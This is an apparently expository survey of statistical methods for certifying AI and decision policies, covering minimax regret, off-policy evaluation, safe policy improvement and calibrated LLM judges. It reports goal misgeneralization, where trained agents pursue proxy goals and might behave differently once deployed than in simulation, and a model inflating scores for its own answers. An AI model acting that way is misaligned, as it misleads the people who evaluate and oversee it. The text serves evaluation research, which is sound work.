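Developers can test a model on held-back data in several ways. In K-fold validation, they split their data into K parts, fit the model K times, leaving out a different part each time, and score each fit on the omitted part. In a prediction competition, a referee scores each entry on a hidden test set. Dominitz and Manski argue that neither method can support general conclusions, because K-fold validation does not account for the other training samples the developer might have drawn, and a test set measures performance on only one set of cases.

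They propose evaluating the whole procedure that turns data into a policy. A state of nature is then a pair of populations, one that supplies the training data and one where the policy will operate. The procedure's score is its maximum regret over all pairs considered possible, with regret averaged over training samples as before.

A test set from one town can miss the harm a policy does in another. Suppose the policy raises recovery by 1 point in the first clinic's town and lowers it by 1 point in the second's, and the second clinic adopts it if the first clinic's trial shows a positive gain. With a standard error of 0.65 points, the second clinic will adopt the policy in 94% of samples, for a regret of 0.94 points. Holding back more of the first clinic's callers for testing would only confirm the gain in the first town. The statistician David Cox raised this concern in his 2001 comment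 on Breiman's case for test sets, warning that prediction under quite different conditions is hazardous without some understanding of the underlying process, and Breiman agreed in his reply.

The main practical objection is the amount of computation. Evaluating a procedure in 1,000 states with 1,000 training samples each takes a million training runs. If the model takes an hour to train, those runs would take 114 years on one machine. Even then, 1,000 states would barely cover a few characteristics. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that their approach is often computationally demanding and call for research to make it feasible in more settings.

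*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* calculates maximum regret for a smaller problem, in which a planner predicts each patient's risk of illness and treats those whose risk is above a threshold. Maximum regret falls to zero as the sample grows if the model has the right form and the threshold is optimal. With the wrong form, some regret may remain even in large samples, so the planner should choose the model and the threshold together.

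A clinic that has already fixed its policy can avoid most of the computation. It does not need to know how the algorithm would have performed with other training data, because a fresh trial of the policy accounts for sampling error directly. But it still has to consider every population where the policy might be used, and a developer can make a policy look safe by leaving out difficult populations.

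### When a policy learns the wrong goal

Developers who train an agent in a simulator can create new environments at will, so they can include difficult ones in training. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent may instead learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training.

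*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs there earns almost the full reward. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, it will still run skilfully to the corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which means it leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy remains capable in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing the proxy.

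The formal version calls each possible environment a level, and total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is distinguishing, or revealing, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible reward under the true goal. (This C is a loss of reward, not Ishihara and Kitagawa's constant.) A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are revealing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

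The first theorem concerns training for the highest average reward. Real training is imperfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may produce any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than β × C short of the best true reward.

Suppose that one training level in 1,000 is revealing and training gets within 0.01 of the best average reward. A policy of running to the corner loses at most 1 in each revealing level, or 0.001 on average, so it falls within that margin. If every deployment level is revealing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than half of the possible reward. The theorem proves only that training can produce such a policy.

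The second theorem concerns training a policy to minimize its maximum regret, with levels as the states of nature and reward in place of welfare. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average regret is at most ε under any mix of these levels, including the deployment mix. This is because a policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε.

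In practice, the method trains the agent against an adversary, an algorithm that selects the training levels with the highest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects those mazes more often. Average-reward training would keep sampling them one time in 1,000.

An adversary that minimized the agent's reward might not help, because it could choose a maze in which the cheese is unreachable. Every policy earns zero in that maze, so the agent learns nothing about its goal. Regret is also zero there, so a regret-maximizing adversary has no reason to choose it. Minimax regret has the same advantage over maximin when a planner chooses a treatment.

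#### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three simulated worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The levels that reveal what the mouse learned have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting extra ones.

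The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on revealing levels. Average-reward training needed about 10% revealing levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. With smaller shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on revealing ones.

The adversarial methods generally needed fewer revealing levels. In the corner world, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were revealing, and some did so with even fewer. The most successful adversary could edit levels as well as replay them, and it used the exact highest reward available in each level. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested.

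Most developers cannot calculate the highest possible reward exactly, so the researchers also estimated it as the highest reward the agent had achieved in the level. This estimate can make a poor policy look optimal. If the best possible reward is 0.9 but the agent has never earned more than 0.2, its estimated regret is zero whenever it earns 0.2. In the key world, high rewards are hard to reach by chance in revealing levels, and training with the level-editing adversary and this estimate did worse than ordinary average-reward training.

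#### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. When the researchers removed all revealing levels from the initial training mix, the adversary could create them only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner or make a similar change. The simulator must be able to produce situations that expose the proxy goal, though the developer does not need to know that goal in advance. If an agent could tell the simulator from the real world, even a very realistic level might not reveal how the agent would act in deployment.

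The reward must also be correct in the revealing levels. This is easy to ensure when the reward is for reaching cheese. The clinic, however, would need to know how an unusual caller would recover after each kind of visit, and its records lack that information. A simulator could predict the recovery, but the clinic would then rely on the simulator's model, just as it relied on an outcome model when its written rule never varied.

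Finally, training has to get close to the smallest possible maximum regret, which is much harder than getting close to the best average. If a policy fails completely in one level out of 1,000 equally likely ones, that failure adds only 0.001 to its average regret but raises its maximum regret to 1. The theorem still applies if the adversary does not quite find the worst level, but the bound grows in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. A developer would need a reliable upper bound on regret over every level to certify a particular agent with this theorem, and failing to find a bad level in training does not provide one.

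## How do the guarantees change when an agent acts over many steps?

The clinic examples so far involved one decision per caller. An agent such as the simulated mouse makes many, and each one affects the situations it meets next. Suppose the clinic wants software to follow up each caller for 20 days, choosing each day whether to call her in or wait. At each step, a sequential policy maps the history (all situations and actions recorded up to then) to an action. Its welfare is the average outcome at the end, here the share of callers who have recovered.

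If the software calls someone in on day 3, she may start antibiotics and be in a different condition on day 4 from a similar caller whom the nurses told to wait. The conditions of callers in the clinic's day-4 records reflect the nurses' earlier decisions, so the software would face a different mix of conditions. Disagreements also accumulate over time. If two policies disagree on 20% of days, independently from day to day, nearly 99% of callers will experience at least one disagreement. Agreement on most decisions therefore no longer puts a useful limit on the possible loss.

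### The weight of a whole sequence

The clinic can try to correct for this by reweighting its records. The probability of a sequence is a product of two kinds of factors: the probability that the policy takes each action given the history, and the probability that each new situation follows. The factors for new situations are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the clinic divides the sequence's probability under the new policy π₁ by its probability under the logged policy π₀. With hₜ for the history and aₜ for the action at step t, the weight of a sequence of T steps is

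π₁(a₁ | h₁)/π₀(a₁ | h₁) × π₁(a₂ | h₂)/π₀(a₂ | h₂) × … × π₁(a_T | h_T)/π₀(a_T | h_T).

The average of outcome times weight equals the new policy's welfare if the clinic's data satisfy two assumptions at every step. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) calls the first sequential ignorability. It extends unconfoundedness to each step and requires that, given the recorded history, the logged action is unrelated to the potential outcomes and to the situations that each action would lead to. The second assumption is overlap.

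Suppose the nurses take the action the software would choose with probability 0.8 each day. Only 0.8²⁰ = 1.15% of the recorded sequences match the software's choices on all 20 days. Each of these gets a weight of 87 and the others get zero, so about 115 of 10,000 records are usable. At a recovery rate of 70%, a sample of 115 has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for a sample of 10,000. Over 40 days, about one of the 10,000 records would match, and over 80 days the clinic would need about 57 million records to expect one match.

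Policies that randomize have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights is 2.8 at 4 steps, 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. But when the variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated sequences, it was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the rare sequences with enormous weights did not appear in the sample. A clinic therefore cannot rely on its estimated standard error to reveal the problem. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the calculations often exceeded the largest number the computer could store, and the paper advises strong scepticism about any conclusion drawn when that happens.

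The problem is much smaller for a policy close to current practice. If the nurses took the software's action 99% of the time, 82% of the 20-day records would match. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) is part of recent work that studies only such policies, to keep the variance low.

### Combining steps from different sequences

Sequence weights waste data. A record that departs from the software's choices only on day 17 gets a weight of zero, even though it shows what happened after 19 relevant choices. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the curse of horizon and notes that it arises even in simple problems where a moderately large dataset clearly contains the necessary information.

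The clinic can use the discarded steps if the process is Markov, meaning that the next situation depends only on the current one and the action. On any given day, about 8,000 of its 10,000 records show the action the software would choose, and the clinic can chain together steps from different callers. Each weight then compares how often a situation and action would occur together under the new policy with how often they do in the logs. These weights need not grow with the number of steps. But *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* notes that if the records leave out part of the situation, the variance of generic methods, including doubly robust ones, generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a temperature of 38.5°C is an incomplete description if callers on their first day of fever recover differently from those on their sixth.

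Even in a Markov process, the logs may lack situations that the new policy would often reach. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) fill such gaps with a limited number of new runs, called probes. They measure the mismatch by squaring each situation–action pair's share under the new policy, dividing by its share in the data, and adding up the results. A perfect match gives 1. A pair that makes up 10% of the new policy's steps but 0.1% of the data adds 0.1²/0.001 = 10, and probes that raise its share of the data to 1% would cut that contribution to 1. Their method, CAD, designs the probes to minimize this sum and updates the design as results come in.

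The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in estimating the new policy's total reward, which was about 3 in the grid world and 14 in the lunar lander game.

| Task | Steps, at most | Logs and probes | Logs only | Probes that follow the new policy | Probes designed by CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 20 | 500 and 5 | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Lunar lander | 1,000 | 5,000 and 200 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
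| Simulated driving in recorded traffic | 80 | 1,000 and 50 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In the driving study, the standard sequence-weighting and doubly robust estimates were so unstable that Li and colleagues left them out of the comparison. CAD's advantage is largest when there are few probes. With 200 probes in the grid world, simply running the new policy worked about as well, and in one driving setting it worked slightly better.

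None of these estimates comes with a usable certificate. With the grid experiment's settings, the theorem's bound on the mean square error exceeds 10 billion, while the actual error was about 0.09. An auditor who can run the new policy 200 times can compute an ordinary confidence interval from the results, without assuming that the process is Markov.

### How hidden confounding compounds

A hidden influence too weak to matter in one decision can dominate the estimate for a long sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions have no effect at all. In a version for the clinic, half of callers have an unrecorded trait, and only they recover. Each day the nurses call in 52.4% of those with the trait and 47.6% of the others, a ratio of 1.1. Among callers seen on all 20 days, those with the trait outnumber the others by 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 to 1, so 87% recover.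 Among those never called in, 13% do. Even with unlimited records, reweighting would estimate that daily visits raise the recovery rate by 74 percentage points, when they don't change it.

In the clinic's records of single decisions, the case for the learned policy held even when hidden factors could have an influence of up to 1.75. Over 20 steps, an influence of only 1.028 per step compounds to about that much.

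The problem is easier to manage if hidden factors affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis treatment in which an unrecorded illness may influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, but later care follows a protocol. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any cap up to 5.6 on the hidden factor's influence, while a simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75. Beyond about 10 steps, lack of overlap still made estimation difficult.

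Hidden factors that last, such as a caller's general frailty, are harder to deal with than ones that vary independently from day to day. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when hidden factors last. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive sharp bounds for processes that continue indefinitely, but these are so hard to compute that in practice they approximate them.

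### Certifying an improvement over the baseline

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Their method uses reweighted sequences to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's welfare, and keeps the baseline unless the bound is high enough. If 80% of the clinic's 115 matching callers recovered, the one-sided 95% bound would be 0.80 − 1.645 × 0.037 = 0.74, and the clinic could certify an improvement on its current 70%. If 75% recovered, the bound would be 0.68 and the nurses would keep making the decisions. *SNPL* (2025) applies such a test to several outcomes at once and returns the baseline unless at least one policy's corrected lower bounds are all above zero. It adds random noise when it narrows down the candidates, which limits how much the selection overfits to chance patterns in the data.

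These tests accept or reject a whole policy. The clinic could instead estimate how each action changes the situation and then plan with the estimated model, but a guarantee for every situation takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 100 possible situations and two actions, and each step counts 5% less than the one before. Two bounds in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) together imply that the clinic would need about 22 million observations of each action in each situation to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that planning with the model loses no more than 5% of the range of possible total rewards.

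Baseline bootstrapping, which Romain Laroche and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs less data because it changes the baseline only where data are plentiful. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes the rule. An analyst picks a threshold, say 50 observations. Suppose that in some situation the baseline waits 60% of the time, phones 39% of the time and sends an ambulance 1% of the time, and that the records contain 600, 390 and 10 cases of each. The new policy still sends an ambulance 1% of the time, because 10 cases fall below the threshold, and gives the other 99% to whichever of waiting and phoning looks better in the estimated model.

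The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's welfare is at most ζ below the baseline's. This limits the loss but does not certify a gain. A higher threshold makes ζ smaller and leaves more of the baseline unchanged. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data needed by using known relationships between transitions, so observations of one transition help estimate another.

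Baseline bootstrapping also assumes that the baseline is safe. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a shield, which blocks any action whose worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe situation before the goal is too high. They calculate the worst case from confidence intervals for every transition. If a model has 1,000 transitions and the intervals must all hold with 95% confidence, an action that staff took 100 times without an accident could still have an accident risk of about 23%. After 10,000 times without an accident, the risk could still be about 2%. In most of their experiments on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. The user has to know which situations are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

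### Evaluating both policies in the same state of nature

Petrik and colleagues choose the policy with the highest worst-case gain over the baseline, which they call minimizing robust baseline regret. Safe policy learning uses the same criterion for single decisions. In their example, an agent makes two decisions. The consequences of the first are certain, but the second leads to either +10 or −10, depending on the state of nature. The baseline makes the best available choice at the second step, but its choice at the first step yields 1 less than the best option.

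| State of nature | Baseline's total | Optimal policy's total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | −10 | −9 | 1 |

Hess and colleagues' guarantee for single decisions compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. In this example, a test that does the same compares −9 with 10 and rejects the optimal policy. Comparing both policies in the same state shows that the new policy gains 1 in every possible state. The choice of comparison matters more over many steps, because most of the uncertainty about a long future may be common to both policies.

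Randomizing can provide a guarantee that no fixed choice provides. In another of the paper's examples, one action gains 1 in the first state of nature and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but a coin toss between them guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 in either state.

The drawback is that finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst state for a given policy. Petrik and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the consequences of the baseline's actions as known exactly, which is reasonable when there are extensive logs from the baseline. This approximation also finds the optimal policy in the example above, and it did clearly better than the separate worst-case test in a simulated customer-service problem when data were scarce. But it ignores a real source of error, so the resulting policy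 still needs to be checked on fresh data.

### Harm and exploration along the way

An average over sequences can hide harm at individual steps. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, imagine four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and cuts this harm rate to one quarter.

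Before learning a policy, their method subtracts from each outcome a penalty proportional to the estimated harm rate. It assumes a Markov process and no hidden confounding. It also needs the correlation between a patient's outcomes under two treatments, which cannot be estimated from any data, so they try several values. On 8,916 synthetic HIV patients followed for 60 months, a policy learned without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With a moderate penalty, the average outcome fell to between 5.1 and 5.2 and the harm rate to between 8% and 11%, depending on the assumed correlation. The historical treatments had an average outcome of 3.3 and a harm rate of 38%.

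These figures do not certify the new policy. Li and colleagues reweighted single months rather than whole sequences, so the evaluation uses the mix of patients that the historical treatments produced, not the mix the new policy would create. The definition of harm also covers only the current step, so it would count a treatment as harmful if it made this month worse to prevent a relapse next year.

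Sometimes an agent has to learn in the real environment because the logs contain too little data. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy that already meets a safety budget. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then returning to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action with an estimate of 5 goes ahead because the total is 9. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

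SOOPER is proven, with high probability, to keep expected cost within the budget in every training episode and to shrink its average shortfall from the best safe policy to zero. The proof assumes a cautious policy that is safe, known limits on how sharply the environment can change, and a model whose stated uncertainty is reliable. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the budget in all five runs. The neural networks used in practice are not guaranteed to state their uncertainty as reliably as the proof assumes, so the theorem does not cover the car results, which are evidence only about that setup. The theorem also limits only expected cost, so an occasional serious accident is still possible.

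### Dynamic treatment rules and agents that use tools

Econometricians study sequential policies as dynamic treatment regimes, for example in job training with several stages. Sakaguchi (2024), in *Robust Learning for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Observational Data*, learns regimes in which each decision can depend on the whole history, without assuming a Markov process. The method starts with the last stage and uses doubly robust scores to pick the best rule from a chosen class. It then moves back one stage at a time, judging each rule by its expected outcomes under the later rules already chosen. He applies it to a US experiment on class size, using pupils' kindergarten results to choose their type of class in first grade. The learned regime had better estimated results than putting all pupils in the same type of class.

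For a fixed number of stages, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for a single decision. The theorem requires every action the regime might take to have some minimum probability at each stage. If that minimum is 0.2, a particular sequence of two actions may occur in only 4% of records, and a particular sequence of 20 actions in only about one in 100 trillion. The rules for later stages must also be flexible enough to choose well after any history. Otherwise the method fits them to the mix of histories that past decisions produced, which the new rules for earlier stages will change. Like Athey and Wager's result for single decisions, the theorem does not certify a gain over the status quo.

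An agent that uses tools, for example to search files and run commands, is likely to violate several of these assumptions. Its situation includes the contents of files, websites and other programs, but logs often record only the parts the agent looked at. An analyst can treat the whole transcript as the situation, which removes the need for a Markov assumption about anything smaller. But hardly any two long transcripts are the same, so few steps share a situation and can be combined.

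Hidden confounding can be less of a problem when software makes the decisions than when nurses do, provided the log records all of the agent's inputs. The problem returns when people intervene, for instance by halting a run because of something they noticed on another screen. A few such interventions per run may be enough to matter, because small influences compound quickly.

Overlap is probably the hardest condition to meet. An agent that writes its own commands may never repeat one exactly, a problem common to all systems that generate text. In the driving study, the auditors sorted continuous steering and acceleration into 25 types of action. Sorting an agent's commands the same way would require assuming that commands of one type have similar effects, but two commands that differ by a single character can delete different files.

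## Can usage logs and automated judges certify a language model?

A new language model rarely repeats the replies in past logs, but a developer can run it on stored prompts to see what it would have written. Finding out how people would have fared with those replies is harder. Usage logs record outcomes, but they are misleading when users choose which model to use.

Suppose the clinic's nurses type notes on each call and then have one of two language models, A or B, draft the advice. Half of the callers sound breathless, which the nurses hear but leave out of their notes. With A's drafts, 60% of breathless callers and 90% of the others recover, compared with 65% and 95% with B's. The nurses use B for 80% of breathless callers and for 20% of the others. In the logs, 71% of callers recover after B's drafts and 84% after A's, so B looks 13 points worse even though it is 5 points better for each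 group.

### Combining an experiment with replay

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe this problem with five variables. X is the recorded context (the nurse's notes), U is the user's unrecorded state (breathlessness), A is the model, M is its output (the draft), and Y is the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. U can influence both A and Y. They assume that the model affects the outcome only through its output. This assumption would fail if nurses trusted some drafts more because of the model's name.

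The data come from three sources. The log is large, but users chose which model to use. A small experiment picks the model at random and records outcomes. Replay runs each model on stored contexts and records what it writes, but no outcomes. The method needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A1: randomization | Chance alone decides which model drafts the advice in the experiment | Nurses discard a draft and try the other model |
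| A2: valid replay | Replayed drafts have the same distribution as live ones and stay within the range of drafts in the experiment | The provider updates the model |
| A3: stable outcomes | Given the notes, the draft and breathlessness, recovery is equally likely in the log, the experiment and later use | Nurses follow drafts less carefully once the experiment ends |
| A4: no hidden influence on the output | Given the notes and the model, the draft does not depend on breathlessness | The model hears the call, but the log stores only the notes |
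| A5: same population | The experiment has the same mix of calls as later use | The experiment runs only in summer |

The proof has four steps. First, randomization makes breathless callers equally common under both models, and A4 means that the draft adds no information about breathlessness. Among callers with the same notes, every draft therefore goes to the same mix of callers, and the average outcome after a draft is a fair score for it. Second, A3 carries these scores over to later use. Third, replay shows how often each model would write each draft, so the clinic can average the scores to get the model's value for those notes:

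value of model a in context x = average of r(x, M) over replayed outputs M,

where r(x, m) is the mean outcome in the experiment for context x and output m. Fourth, A5 lets the clinic average these values over all its calls.

For example, suppose that every draft for a certain kind of fever recommends either a same-day or a routine visit. In the experiment, 80% of callers recover after a draft that recommends a same-day visit, and 70% after one that recommends a routine visit. If A recommends same-day visits 30% of the time in replay and B 60%, their values are 73% and 76%.

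This argument does not use the log, although the log can reduce estimation error afterwards. The clinic could also compare the two models fairly from the experiment alone, using average recovery under each. Replay makes better use of scarce outcomes. If 200 experimental outcomes are spread over 20 models, each model has about 10, and its recovery rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With replay, each outcome helps to evaluate every model that writes similar drafts. But real drafts are almost all different, so the clinic needs a statistical model to predict scores from text, and the theorem does not cover that model's errors. The theorem also covers only language models that were included in the experiment.

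### How much do the logs help?

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of predicting scores. In their summarization benchmark, 20 systems summarized 48 news articles, and a language model rated each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four invented types of user gave these qualities different weights. The researchers then simulated a small experiment and a usage log in which a user's type could influence the choice of system. Each method recommended a system for each held-out article. The table shows average regret, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

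| Log records and experimental outcomes | Log only | Experiment only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 and 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 and 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 and 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 experimental outcomes, and made little difference with 200. These differences may be partly noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 outcomes was 0.0170 in one row and 0.0140 in another, presumably by chance. The results also depended on the measure of quality. When credit went mainly to summaries that scored above 0.9, the experiment-only method had lower regret (0.038) than pooling (0.042) or the log alone (0.048).

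The coding benchmark used proposed fixes for real software issues. Its outcome combined whether a fix worked with qualities such as its size and how well it kept to the issue. One method used the log only to learn a compact description of each fix, then used the experiment to predict outcomes. When the outcome ignored whether a fix worked, this method's regret was slightly lower, by 0.004, than that of the best log-only or pooled method. When the outcome gave full weight to whether a fix worked, its regret was 0.042 higher, because the description contained little information about this.

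The researchers built the logs and experiments from stored outputs, so these benchmarks do not show whether the five assumptions hold in live use. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized evaluation.

### Why the theorem does not cover conversations

Assumption A4 restricts the theorem to single-round use. In a conversation, a breathless caller may answer the model's questions differently from other callers. Her answers influence the model's later messages, so the transcript depends on breathlessness even among callers with the same notes and the same model, and A4 fails in general. Replay can also fail, because a stored answer to A's question may make no sense as an answer to the question B would have asked.

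The clinic can still assign whole conversations to models at random and compare average outcomes. This does not require A4 or replay, but it takes as many callers as an ordinary trial.

### Calibrating an automated judge

Many uses of language models have no outcome to count, as the clinic has recoveries, so developers often have another language model, called a judge, score the replies. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025, revised 2026), Landesberg and Narayan tested whether these scores support valid confidence intervals. Five policies answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The base policy was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Three others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with different instructions, and a larger Llama model. The fifth gave deliberately confusing and unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano judged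 every reply, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores that counted as the truth.

In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores never contained the true average. Adding prompts narrows these intervals but doesn't reduce the judge's bias. The raw averages were typically off by 0.08, while the standard error over 4,961 prompts would be about 0.003 if scores between 0 and 1 had a standard deviation of 0.2. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found 0% coverage when the judge's bias was large.

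Landesberg and Narayan corrected the scores using a small sample of replies with reference labels. They fitted a curve that converts judge scores into expected reference scores, with the option of adjusting for length because judges often favour long replies. They then averaged the converted scores over all replies and added the average remaining error in the labelled sample. This reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023. Intervals that included the uncertainty in the curve contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with only 15–52% for intervals that ignored it. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

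Precision depends mostly on the number of labels. Suppose a judge's average over 5,000 of the clinic's replies is 0.80, and doctors rate 250 of those replies 0.06 lower on average than the judge. The corrected average is 0.74. If the gap between doctor and judge has a standard deviation of 0.16, the correction has a standard error of 0.01, and scoring more replies with the judge would not reduce that error.

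Calibration improved rankings less than it improved intervals. Raw scores ordered 91% of policy pairs correctly, and calibrated scores that accounted for length ordered 94% correctly. Using all the prompts and labelling 5% of replies brought accuracy to 99%, at about one fourteenth of the cost of labelling every reply.

### When the judge is biased towards one model

Correcting an automated judge's approval rates with error rates measured on one model can make a comparison with another model less accurate. Suppose 70% of the replies from both A and B are good. For A, the judge approves 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, or 69% overall. B writes longer replies, and the judge approves 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, or 78.5% overall. The standard correction for a yes-or-no judge subtracts the approval rate for bad replies from the overall rate, then divides by the difference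 between the approval rates for good and bad replies. With A's rates, it gives (0.69 − 0.20)/0.70 = 70% for A and (0.785 − 0.20)/0.70 = 84% for B. The correction increases B's false advantage from 9.5 percentage points to 14.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this kind of difference as the main risk when several models share a calibration. Calibrating each model separately avoids this risk, but the estimates become unstable when there are few labels. They can also be biased if the labelled replies differ from those in the test, and the paper's diagnostics would not detect this.

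Landesberg and Narayan therefore audit each policy by labelling some of its replies and testing whether the average remaining error is zero. The three ordinary variants of the base policy passed. The unhelpful policy failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. Their method reports no value for a policy that fails, but it still ranked this one last. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o mini's scores for its own answers were 0.065 too high, so they advise against letting a model judge itself without an audit.

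Passing the audit does not show that the bias is zero, because the recommended 50 to 200 labels per policy can be too few to detect a small bias. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02, and the test will usually miss a bias of 0.03. A clinic hoping to certify a 3-point gain would do better to estimate each model's bias and include that estimate's uncertainty in its bound. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 1,600 labels per model. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, such as overrating advice to older callers and underrating advice to younger ones.

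Another problem is that the reference scores came from GPT-5. A valid interval in this experiment contains GPT-5's average score, which may differ from the average that users or experts would give. If both judges score confident replies higher, calibration will not remove that tendency. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the reference reflects what the people concerned value, and they expect most organisations to use human ratings or business outcomes rather than a model's scores. The clinic could use recovery as its reference, but only for replies that callers received.

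### Reusing ratings of an older model

An organisation that has ratings of an older model's replies may want to reweight them to evaluate a new model. Landesberg and Narayan tried this with the base policy's replies. A reply is a long sequence of words, so the weights vary enormously, as they do for decisions over many steps. For the three policies that differed from the base, the weights reduced the effective sample size to less than 1% of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the method still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing.

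Smoothing could not supply replies missing from the log. Only 19–49% of the logged replies fell within the range typical of these three policies, compared with 80% for the same model with a new seed. This mismatch made the lower bound on the standard error 24 to 61 times higher, so reaching the same precision as without the mismatch would take roughly 570 to 3,700 times as many records. By the bound's formula, a share of 19% alone would only double the standard error. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from differences in how often the policies write particular replies within that range.

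The probabilities behind the weights were unreliable too. For the same model with a new seed, the effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Major closed-model providers did not offer a way to calculate these probabilities for their chat models.

Matching replies by meaning avoids the need for these probabilities. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) represent each reply as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They give more weight to old replies that resemble the new model's, and use the judge's errors on those old replies to correct the judge's scores for the new ones. In their experiments, this worked better than reweighting by probability.

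The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on replies with similar embeddings. This is another form of extrapolation, like assuming that recovery changes slowly with temperature. The embeddings of "go to hospital if the fever returns" and "do not go to hospital if the fever returns" may be close, but a judge that overlooks the "not" would make very different errors on the two replies.

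Generating fresh replies avoids the need for overlap and was Landesberg and Narayan's most accurate approach. This approach is enough when someone can assess a reply by reading it. The clinic can generate new advice for last year's callers, but it cannot observe whether they would have recovered after following it.

### What happens when a policy optimizes the score?

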